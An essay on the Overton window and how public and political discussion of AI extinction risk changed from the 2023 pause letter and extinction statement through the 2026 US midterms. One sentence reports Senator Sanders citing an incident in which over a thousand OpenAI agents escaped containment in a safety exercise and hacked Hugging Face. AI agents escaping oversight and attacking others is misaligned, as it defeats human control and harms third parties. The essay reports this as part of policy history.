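# The Overton window and the shift since 2023 in acceptable talk of AI extinction risk

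## What is the Overton window, and how is it supposed to move?

The Overton window is the range of policies on an issue that politicians can support at a given time without serious electoral risk. In 2023 two American nonprofits published short texts on the dangers of artificial intelligence: the Future of Life Institute's "pause letter" in March and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence "extinction statement" in May. Many people have since said that these texts widened the window enough for politicians to discuss extinction risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The policies in dispute range from leaving its developers alone to forbidding them to build it.

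### Overton's idea

Joseph Overton (1960–2003) was an engineer who became senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Midland, Michigan. According to the Mackinac Center (2025), in the mid-1990s he wanted to explain to possible donors how an organisation that takes no part in elections and doesn't vote on bills can still influence policy. He made a brochure with a cardboard slider, as his colleague Joseph Lehman recalled in *How the politically unthinkable can become mainstream* (2024), a New York Times article reprinted by Pulse Uganda. The brochure listed the possible policies on one issue, and moving the slider changed which ones fell inside the "window of political possibility". Overton seems to have left no other written account. An essay in The New Republic from the 2016 election campaign even claims that he never put the idea on paper.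 He died in a plane crash in 2003, and Lehman, later the Center's president, gave the window its present name.

Lehman (2009) describes arranging every policy on an issue in order from less free to more free, which for the libertarian Overton meant from more government intervention to less. Overton drew the scale vertically, with freedom at the top, so that nobody would mistake it for the left-right scale. At any one time, a group of neighbouring policies on the scale is politically acceptable, and those above and below it are not. In a later essay, The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window*, Lehman defined a "safe" policy as one that does not put the lawmaker's re-election at risk. The order does not imply that some policies are better than others, since one can line up tax rates from zero to 100 percent without deciding which is best.

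Overton's usual example was schooling in Michigan, which Russell (2006) describes in the earliest article on the window for general readers from the Mackinac Center, a think tank. The scale runs from full parental choice of school at the top to a government monopoly, with no private schools or home schooling, at the bottom. In the 1980s a Michigan politician could propose small changes to the rules on home schooling, and private schools were part of the status quo, but charter schools (publicly funded schools that operate with some independence from the ordinary system) were outside the window. Some years later politicians could advocate all of these without losing at the polls. A timeline published by the Center shows that it called for charter schools in 1988 and that Michigan adopted a charter school law in 1993. Bills to remove the cap on their number failed between 1999 and 2002, and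 in 2011 the legislature voted to phase the cap out. The timeline fits Overton's theory, but the Center compiled it to illustrate its own influence, and the order of events alone cannot establish that influence.

In Michigan, the upper edge of the window rose as politicians became able to support charter schools. That change alone would have widened the window, because new policies would have become acceptable while the old ones stayed acceptable. But Russell adds that the lower edge rose as well, since it became unwise to propose new restrictions on home schooling and school choice. The window therefore shifted, with old policies dropping out as new ones came in. The window on drunk driving also shifted. Americans took a lenient view of it until the campaign that Candace Lightner began in 1980 with Mothers Against Drunk Driving, and the Mackinac Center says a politician who proposed weaker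 laws now would be wildly unpopular. Mackinac writers sometimes use "shift" for both kinds of movement, but the difference matters for AI. A politician may become free to propose a ban on superintelligence while colleagues remain free to oppose all regulation, which would widen the window without shifting it.

### What comes first

In Lehman's account, policy change follows political change, which follows social change. The broadcaster Glenn Beck had said on Fox television that politicians move the window, and Lehman replied that this does happen but is "a rare and special case". Most politicians who step outside the window invite a very hard re-election campaign. The Week's *The Overton window explained* quotes Lehman as saying that a politician's usual job is "detecting where the window is" and then moving to fit it.

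The reasoning behind this comes from public choice theory, a branch of economics that treats politicians as self-interested, like everyone else. Russell argues that politicians want to keep their seats, so their constituents' ideas constrain them even when they have no interest in those ideas. A think tank therefore wastes its effort if it presses lawmakers to pass a bill outside the window. It should instead try to change opinion, through research and by teaching the public and lawmakers, and let the politicians follow.

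Experiments support the premise that voters punish extremity. *The Causal Effect of Candidate Extremity on Citizens’ Preferences* (2024) reports conjoint experiments from several countries, in which people judge candidates whose traits the researchers vary at random. Extremity reduced a candidate's support by 16 percentage points on average. Citizens penalised extreme candidates in their own party as well as in the other, and they penalised an extreme style of speech separately from an extreme position. The penalty may well be smaller in elections, because real voters often know less about a candidate's positions than the participants in such experiments.

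The causes of a shift are less definite than the slogan about social change suggests. Lehman concedes in The Daily Wire that no single mechanism moves the window and that a crisis can move it as far as years of argument would, as when the COVID-19 pandemic shifted it towards government control almost overnight. False beliefs can move it too. The Mackinac Center gives the example of the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which helped build support for the war. So the window's position is not evidence that the ideas inside it are true. The essay in The New Republic objects that the theory explains more about the activists who supposedly move the window than about the voters who change their minds. It also argues that Republicans and Democrats now have separate windows and that there is no national one. This second objection applies only to issues that divide the parties.

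Many accounts also credit Overton with a scale he did not devise. In 2006 the conservative writer Joshua Treviño, who worked at a free-market think tank, listed six steps by which an idea becomes legitimate: unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular, policy. The liberal site Daily Kos reproduced much of his text. Treviño offered the steps as a description of what think tanks do, then introduced Overton's window as "one useful tool" for doing it. Overton's scale ranks policies by how much government they involve, whereas Treviño's follows a single idea as its reputation improves. Writers who merge the two scales disagree about where the window's edge falls. Treviño called school vouchers "acceptable" and put them inside the window, but The New Republic puts "acceptable" policies just outside it.

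### The tactic of the extreme proposal

The blogger at Daily Kos learned from Treviño that one should argue for extreme positions and accept the initial criticism, because formerly radical positions will then look moderate by comparison. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, and the lesson has since become more famous than the theory. Beck's thriller *The Overton Window* (2010) brought a sinister version of the idea to a large audience, with a villain who uses the window to manipulate the country.

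Lehman has always rejected this reading. In his view, the window describes how ideas come in and out of fashion and is no more a tactic than gravity is. According to The New Republic, Overton himself preferred arguing for an "unthinkable" idea to asking for small changes. But he wanted that idea adopted. The tactic requires only that the extreme proposal make something else look mild, even if the proposal is a bad one or nobody means it.

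In early 2021, the journalist Matthew Yglesias attacked the tactic of promoting extreme proposals to move the window, which he called the "mutant" Overton window, in Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window*. He grants that framing effects occur. Joe Biden's 2020 health care platform seemed moderate largely because Bernie Sanders had campaigned for single-payer insurance, in which the government pays for everyone's care. But Sanders believed in single-payer, other countries have it, and he was trying to persuade people that it was a good idea. When the extreme proposal is a bad one, Yglesias expects backlash. His main example is "abolish the police", a slogan that some commentators welcomed for its effect on the window. He says it made Democratic leaders want to avoid the subject of police reform altogether. He also asks readers whether the other side's extremists have ever made its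 moderates more attractive to them. His examples are well chosen, but they don't establish a general rule, and police reform might have stalled without the slogan.

*Centrist by Comparison* (Simonovits 2017) tested the contrast effect directly in six survey experiments. Some respondents chose between a moderate liberal and a moderate conservative policy, while others saw the same two options plus an extreme one. Adding the extreme option made the moderate policy on its side look more centrist and increased support for it. Respondents' own positions on the issues showed no sign of changing. This suggests the tactic can work, at least for the few minutes that a survey takes. However, the experiments covered ordinary issues in American politics, and they didn't include opponents warning that the moderate policy was just a first step toward the extreme one.

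Later experiments on social movements complicate the result. Sociologists call the more extreme faction of a movement its radical flank. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) varied the flank's demands and methods independently. Their 2,772 participants read about one group and then about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of them within a year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged property and threw stones at the cars of oil company employees. Radical methods raised mean support for the moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2. In a similar experiment on animal rights, which used a shorter scale, they raised it from 5.01 to 5.25. Both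 increases were small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment.

This is a problem for the tactic, which relies on extreme demands and not on stone-throwing. Both sets of findings may be right if people judge a policy by the policies next to it and judge a group by what its members do. Radical demands also reduced support for the group making them, from 4.46 to 2.53 in the animal rights experiment. Simpson and colleagues point out that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which favours contrast. With more time in between, the bad impression of the radicals might have spread to the moderates.

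Other researchers have found this benefit only under some conditions. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) showed people invented newspaper articles about environmental protests. A violent flank increased support for the peaceful group among 485 British participants, but among 455 Americans the main effect was lower support for the violent group. In *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, moderate climate activists benefited from a radical flank only when they actively distanced themselves from it, not when they endorsed its actions. Simpson and colleagues looked for backlash against a whole cause and found none, but Stanford GSB describes other work by Willer in which conservatives' support for the anti-abortion movement fell after they read about activists blocking a clinic entrance.

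An extreme proposal might also work by drawing attention to its issue, rather than by making other proposals look moderate. *Voting Under Salience Bias and Strategic Extremism* (Bilgin and Destan, 2024) models voters with limited attention who judge candidates by their spending on two issues. Voters give extra weight to the issue on which a candidate departs more sharply from the average, so an extreme position makes its issue count for more. Under some conditions, even a candidate who gets no votes can change the result by drawing attention to an issue on which another candidate is strong. An experiment with a representative sample of Turkish voters, who chose between hypothetical candidates on climate and defence, supported the model. For a subject that few voters had thought about, such as AI in early 2023, this attention could matter more than contrast.

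### Four things under one name

People now use Overton's term loosely. The Mackinac Center has collected examples that include the Overton window of men's footwear. Even careful writers switch between meanings. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window* first defines it as "the acceptable range of public discourse" and a few lines later quotes the Center's definition, which is about what politicians can support and still win re-election. Overton's window covers only what politicians can safely propose, but people often confuse this with what can be said without ridicule, what the public believes, and what becomes law.

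The four can change separately. A belief may be common among voters while people who voice it in public are still laughed at, or a subject may become respectable at conferences before most voters have heard of it. Overton's theory predicts that public belief will sooner or later change what politicians can propose, but that prediction needs checking. A policy can also be inside the window without becoming law. Sanders's Medicare for All bill had no Senate co-sponsors when he introduced it in 2013 and 16 four years later, according to Pulse Uganda's reprint. That is good evidence that the window moved, since senators had put their names to something they would once have avoided, but the bill did not pass.

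Overton's window applies to policies, so a bill to halt the development of superintelligence can be inside or outside it, but strictly the claim "AI could kill everyone" cannot. Press coverage and the standing of the speakers are evidence of what people can say, polls of what they believe, and statutes of what has become law. Evidence about the window itself comes from what candidates and legislators propose and whether it loses them votes, because scientists and company executives who warn of extinction may risk their reputations but not elected office.

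## What did the 2023 statements say, what were they for, and what did critics object to?

In early 2023, a scientist who said publicly that AI might kill everyone risked ridicule. An exchange at the White House on 30 March gives an idea of the tone. The day before, the Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had released its pause letter. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), a reporter asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as the signatories wanted. Asher's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (2023) identifies the reporter as Peter Doocy of Fox News. Jean-Pierre replied that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October, already addressed many of the signatories' concerns. Doocy then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence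 Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, who had warned that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked whether she would agree "that does not sound good", and the room laughed.

Jean-Pierre laughed too, and remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" She told him there was "a comprehensive process in place" and soon after thanked him "for the drama". The next reporter apologised for turning to "a little more serious topic" and brought up Evan Gershkovich, an American journalist Russia had just detained. Doocy had phrased his question as a joke, which was evidently an easy way to raise the idea, so the laughter doesn't prove that the people in the room thought it absurd.

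The Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement two months later, on 30 May. At that day's briefing, a reporter whom Jean-Pierre addressed as Peter, probably Doocy again, said that experts now put the extinction risk from AI "right up there with nuclear war and a pandemic" and asked whether President Biden agreed. The White House transcript marks no laughter. Jean-Pierre didn't say whether Biden agreed, only that the government had to mitigate the technology's risks. She attributed the statement to Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, so she seems to have confused the two. On 31 May, according to the White House transcript, another reporter asked John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, whether the council took the warning seriously. Kirby spoke of both "promise" and "peril" and concluded, "we're taking this extremely seriously."

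The official position changed less than the tone. In March, between jokes, Jean-Pierre had also said that the administration was taking the matter "very seriously", and in May neither spokesperson announced a policy or said that extinction was a real possibility. The questions also differed, since Doocy had quoted one man and added a punchline in March, while reporters in May could cite a group of experts. By then the administration had also invited the heads of AI companies to the White House. The transcripts therefore can't show how much of the change in tone was due to the statement.

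### A demand and a priority

The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March 2023 but came out on 29 March, according to GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023). The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the laboratories couldn't arrange this quickly, the signatories said governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, so that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The signatories also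 asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. The closest it comes is a question about whether to develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The same paragraph contains questions about propaganda and job losses.

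More than a thousand people had signed when the letter came out, including Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley. The total on the Future of Life Institute's page is now 31,810. According to the Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text in consultation with Russell, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories saw it only when the Institute asked them to sign. Someone shared the letter on social media before its release, and pranksters added the names of people who had not signed, which the Institute had to remove.

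The extinction statement is 22 words long. Its signatories agree that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The list on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page begins with Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI. It also includes the heads of the three leading laboratories of the time: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories include Bill Gates, professors at Chinese universities and US Representative Ted Lieu.

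Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign the statement because it obliged them to do nothing, whereas the pause letter would have required them to stop their most important work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later explained that the Center had intended its statement to establish a consensus about the risks, and contrasted it with the Institute's call for a pause. A consensus statement needs as many signatories as possible, including people who disagree about other questions, and each added policy drives some of them away.

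The Institute's demand did drive away people on both sides of the debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the expert whom Doocy had quoted, refused to sign because he thought six months was too little. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the start-up Inflection AI, thought the people who wrote the letter had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, he accuses them of "virtue signaling" and says, "It hurts the cause." Yet Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Inflection, signed the extinction statement. The Institute also had to explain what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and suggested measuring it by the amount of computation used in training. It told those who feared that other countries would catch up that six months was too short for that.

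A specific demand also has advantages. Politicians have to support or oppose a halt to training, whereas they can agree that a risk deserves priority and then favour almost any policy, including none. The letter's demand also had a deadline, so journalists returned six months later to ask what had become of the pause. No laboratory had paused, but the organisers got a second round of publicity. The extinction statement could not fail in this way, but nobody could hold its signatories to anything. On the letter's first anniversary, Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, complained in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had admitted the danger and, if anything, had sped up.

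### What the organisers wanted

In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute, described "a huge amount of pent up anxiety" among people who kept quiet for fear of "being branded Luddite scaremongers". He said his main goal for the letter calling for a pause was "to legitimize this", so that people would feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He had never expected an immediate pause. He considered the letter a success because of the conversation that followed, including Senate hearings and politicians who suddenly felt comfortable asking about the subject.

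By the time of this interview, in September 2023, the pause hadn't happened, so Tegmark had an obvious reason to say that it was never the point. In March, however, two days after the letter came out, the Institute wrote in its FAQs that its "central hope" was for the competing companies to pause and coordinate on how to proceed more safely. Axios noticed a similar change in September, when Aguirre put his hopes for slowing AI in a British summit, and called it "a subtle reframing" of the original goal. But the other aim was also in the FAQs, where the Institute described the letter as having "given voice to a huge undercurrent of concern" and suggested that it could help build political will for measures that would take longer than six months. The Institute probably wanted both the pause and the conversation, and emphasised the conversation after the pause didn't happen.

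The Center for AI Safety explained the purpose of its statement when it released it. It wrote on its page that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks of advanced AI. The statement "aims to overcome this obstacle and open up discussion", and to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures share those concerns. In their announcement that day, the organisers said they hoped to bring extinction risk from AI "further into the overton window", using the term in its looser sense of what people can say without ridicule.

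### From private worry to common knowledge

Both organisations assumed that many people were already worried and that the obstacle was that they kept quiet. If that's right, a campaign only has to convince people who already think AI is dangerous that they can say so.

People who keep quiet do so because speaking out is risky, and how risky it is depends on what others are saying. Leahy and Gabe, who favour a halt to the development of human-level AI, describe conversations with AI safety researchers, investors, business people and politicians. They complain that too many of these people would like a halt but think it infeasible, and so advocate something milder. These people avoid stating their real view for fear that nobody will then take them seriously on the milder proposal. Each of them assumes that other people set the window, but their combined silence helps to keep it where it is.

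Suppose a hundred researchers privately worry about extinction, and each would say so in public if at least twenty others did too. At first, nobody speaks. An organiser then collects 21 signatures in confidence and publishes them all at once. Each signatory now has the twenty others they needed, and the remaining 79 researchers can see that their condition is met too. If the organiser had asked the same 21 people to speak one at a time, the first would have refused because they would have had to speak alone.

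For this to work, publication matters as much as the number of names. If an organiser instead wrote privately to each researcher to say that most colleagues were worried, every researcher would know about the worry, but none would know whether the others had received the same letter or would laugh at someone who mentioned it. A short public statement with a list of signatories comes close to creating common knowledge, which means that people believe something, know that others believe it too, and know that this is known. Eminent signatories also make ridicule harder, since a critic can't easily dismiss Hinton as someone who doesn't understand neural networks. Because the text is one sentence long, readers know exactly what the signatories agreed to. The hedged endorsements of the pause letter were less clear, and the Institute acknowledged that some signatories did not agree with all of it.

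Once the names are public, other people can raise the subject without vouching for it. The reporters at the White House in May did not need their own opinion about extinction, because they could ask what the president thought of the experts' opinion. Officials could call the question serious without appearing to have come up with it.

But the mechanism works only if enough researchers are already worried. If only ten of the hundred are, the organiser can't find 21 honest signatures. It also makes a belief safer to voice whether or not the belief is true. And common knowledge among experts doesn't extend to voters. Politicians who read the extinction statement learned that they could mention the risk in respectable company, but not whether supporting a halt would lose them the next election. Lieu's signature is slightly better evidence about how voters would react, though he too endorsed only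 treating the risk as a priority, not a halt.

### Does talk of extinction serve the industry?

Some critics thought the warnings were good publicity for the companies. According to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*, people in the field called the pause letter hype and unnecessary fearmongering, and believed it favoured the established companies, whether or not the authors meant it to. The science writer Philip Ball was still making a version of this objection in 2026. One of the letter's critics was the linguist Emily Bender, who rejected the Institute's conclusions although it had relied on her work. The first citation in the letter's notes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper she co-wrote on the harms of large language models.

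The objection contains two claims that need separate answers. The first is that the warnings work as advertising, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful, and customers and investors like powerful products. The second is that a large company may exaggerate the danger to get rules it can tolerate, since licences and compulsory audits cost it little relative to its revenue but may keep a small competitor out of the market.

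In its FAQs, the Institute answered that AI systems could already compete with humans at many tasks and that no law of nature prevents further progress. "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this," it added, but the implications would be profound if they were right. It also pointed out that some dangers don't depend on human-level AI. In 2022, researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could suggest new biochemical weapons. AI progress since 2023 has weakened the charge that the signatories exaggerated what AI systems could do, but it has not settled whether the systems could cause extinction.

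The objection doesn't explain the motives behind the pause letter well. The leading laboratories did not sign it, and OpenAI would have lost six months of its lead. Musk is the obvious exception, since he announced a competing company, xAI, that July. The objection applies better to the extinction statement, which the heads of the laboratories did sign. But Hinton had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and many other signatories were academics with nothing to sell. A warning may also be right even if executives profit from it, so it has to be judged on its merits.

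Aguirre wrote in 2024 that the large technology companies were "aggressively lobbying against regulation". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that they had raised the alarm in order to be regulated, but it doesn't refute it, because a company can welcome oversight in general and still fight every bill that would bind it, or support only the rules that suit it. Testing the claim would require comparing the rules that each company supported with the rules that would have hurt its competitors.

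### Does it distract from present harms?

Other critics accepted that the signatories were sincere but objected to the statements' likely effect on public attention. AI systems already discriminate, spread false information and displace workers, and these critics feared that a public focused on extinction might neglect the people already being harmed. The Institute replied in its FAQs that the two concerns "are not mutually exclusive". It listed bias, misinformation, the concentration of economic power and environmental damage among the harms it cared about, and cited its support for the EU's AI Act. The pause letter is consistent with this reply, because the watermarks, audits and liability it called for would all help with present harms. The extinction statement gives the reply no similar support, because it mentions no other harm from AI.

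The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with about 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured participants' concern about various risks. If extinction talk distracts people, those who read the catastrophic headlines should have worried less about immediate harms.

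The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they had read, participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, which assumes that people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whatever they read about last.

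A survey experiment can't show whether extinction talk displaces work on present harms, which matters more for policy than whether it changes people's opinions. Participants can report strong concern about two dangers at once, but a legislative committee can't use the same afternoon for hearings on both extinction and biased hiring software, and a foundation that pays for research on superintelligence has less money left for other grants. Legislators and funders might therefore neglect present harms even if no voter's opinion changed. Reading a few headlines also differs from following years of news coverage, in which editors decide what to leave out. Researchers would instead have to track hearing agendas, grant budgets and news coverage over time, and separate the effect of the statements from that of the technology itself.

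## How far has acceptable discussion moved since 2023?

Within five months of the extinction statement's release, two European leaders quoted it in major speeches. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023 and proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the one that advises governments on climate change. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted it on 26 October. He said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet and that Britain would not rush to regulate.

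A week later Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which recognises a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The word "extinction" does not appear in it. The text is more cautious than the two speeches because all the governments had to accept it, but the United States and China both endorsed a warning about problems of control.

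Official speech then moved back. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month, and in June the US Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its institute. Both institutes kept testing models, so officials changed what they said more than what they did.

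While governments talked about growth, the Future of Life Institute asked for much more than it had in 2023. Its October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed it. So did people from opposite ends of American politics, including Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Glenn Beck, whose thriller had made the Overton window notorious. The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign.

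By late 2026 a head of government was again warning about AI. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he fears a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems improve themselves without human direction. He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and protection against misuse, and he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He had also asked the AI Security Institute to publish its briefing to him. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the Institute warned in the briefing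 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

Sunak mentioned extinction three years earlier, whereas the official account of Burnham's remarks does not. But Sunak presented loss of control as a remote possibility, and Burnham thinks it may be close. Neither proposed stopping the development of any AI system.

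### Concern and priority

Pollsters have seldom repeated a question about extinction in the same words, but YouGov has. In April 2023, before the extinction statement, 46 percent of American adults told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might cause the end of the human race. In mid-2025 the figure was 43 percent. Pew Research Center has asked a broader question more regularly. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, and was still 50 percent in 2025. Over that time, officials went from quoting the extinction statement to dismissing safety, but public opinion seems hardly to have followed them in either direction.

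Figures from 2026 are higher, but they come from different questions. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Worrying that AI "could threaten" survival is easier than worrying that it will end the human race, and the poll came in a month of alarming headlines. In October, 64 percent, including majorities of both parties, told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly. But worry about jobs could lead people to say AI is developing too fast as easily as worry about extinction could.

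AI seemed to have become a voting issue in the midterm elections of November 2026, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress, but the exit polls don't measure how many people voted on extinction risk, and the number could be very small. More than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, according to NBC's exit polls, cited by Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. That question combines AI with data centres, which use a lot of electricity and water, and a voter who objects to one next door need not have any opinion about superintelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason interpreted the exit polls as a vote about data centres in *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Voters were still most concerned with the economy, according to Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters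 find Democrats had edge on almost all*, which also draws on NBC's polls.

### What members of Congress had said by January 2026

A January 2026 survey tried to cover every member of Congress. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. A second model, GPT-4o, then scored the statements on how seriously members took human-level AI, how worried they were about existential risk, and how much their views depended on competition with China. The instructions specified that existential risk meant a danger to humanity, not just to the United States.

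About 20 of the 535 members of Congress appeared to take human-level AI seriously. The search found no substantial quotes about AI for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Party made no obvious difference to whether members took human-level AI seriously, but most of those with the highest scores for existential risk were Democrats. About a third of the 20 or so seemed to worry mainly about losing a race to China. Others were blunt about the danger, including Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who was studying for a master's degree in machine learning. He argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too high to ignore.

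The survey covers only what members said in public, not what they believed, and it can't distinguish members who never spoke from those the search missed. The author spot-checked the scores, found them reasonable but noisy, and caught at least one small error in a quotation. A different instruction to the scoring model might have produced a different list. The most important limitation here is that nobody ran the same search in 2023, so the survey can't show movement. It does suggest that members of Congress could mention extinction risk at the start of 2026, and that very few did.

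### September 2026

On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause advanced AI development. The bill would also direct the federal government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence worldwide. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, co-sponsored the bill. Sanders cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

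Days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public post that accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the post had more than 100 million views within days. A very similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI had drawn 6.1 million in 2024. Views measure attention, not agreement, so the reaction of Coxon's colleagues may be more informative. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on keeping AI under control, publicly backed Coxon, put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. In early 2023, scientists had worried about being ridiculed for such statements.

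Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours. In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. Sanders had announced his bill before the post appeared, although Lichtenberg lists it among the reactions to Coxon.

Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and had the support of John Thune, the Republican majority leader. On 10 September, Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators were expected to introduce a bill as early as the following week. By the next morning, Gold (2026) was describing a split over how far the bill should go in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*.

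Under the proposals being discussed, developers would have a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and the commerce secretary could ask them to prove that they were doing so, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models and a clause overriding state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). That clause was likely to cause trouble because Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had said she would oppose overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

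Other members used the moment to promote bills they already had. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed for a vote on their 2025 bill for a federal programme to test advanced AI. In a letter to congressional leaders, they wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, was promoting a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

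Opponents also spoke openly. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies could regulate themselves and that "we cannot have a moratorium", because the United States would lose its edge over China. Both remarks appear in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Several senators also told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, a week after Coxon's post. By 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar had acknowledged that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

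### After the midterms

The Democrats take control of Congress on 3 January 2027, which will give them the power to subpoena companies. Some of them now talk about losing control of AI alongside electricity bills. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for majority leader (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He asked for independent evaluation of AI models and a Senate committee devoted to AI. He also wanted the Senate to "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI systems develop better AI systems, so that these systems don't advance "beyond our ability to control them". Days earlier he had proposed regulating the most advanced models like nuclear weapons and airplanes, according to *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026).

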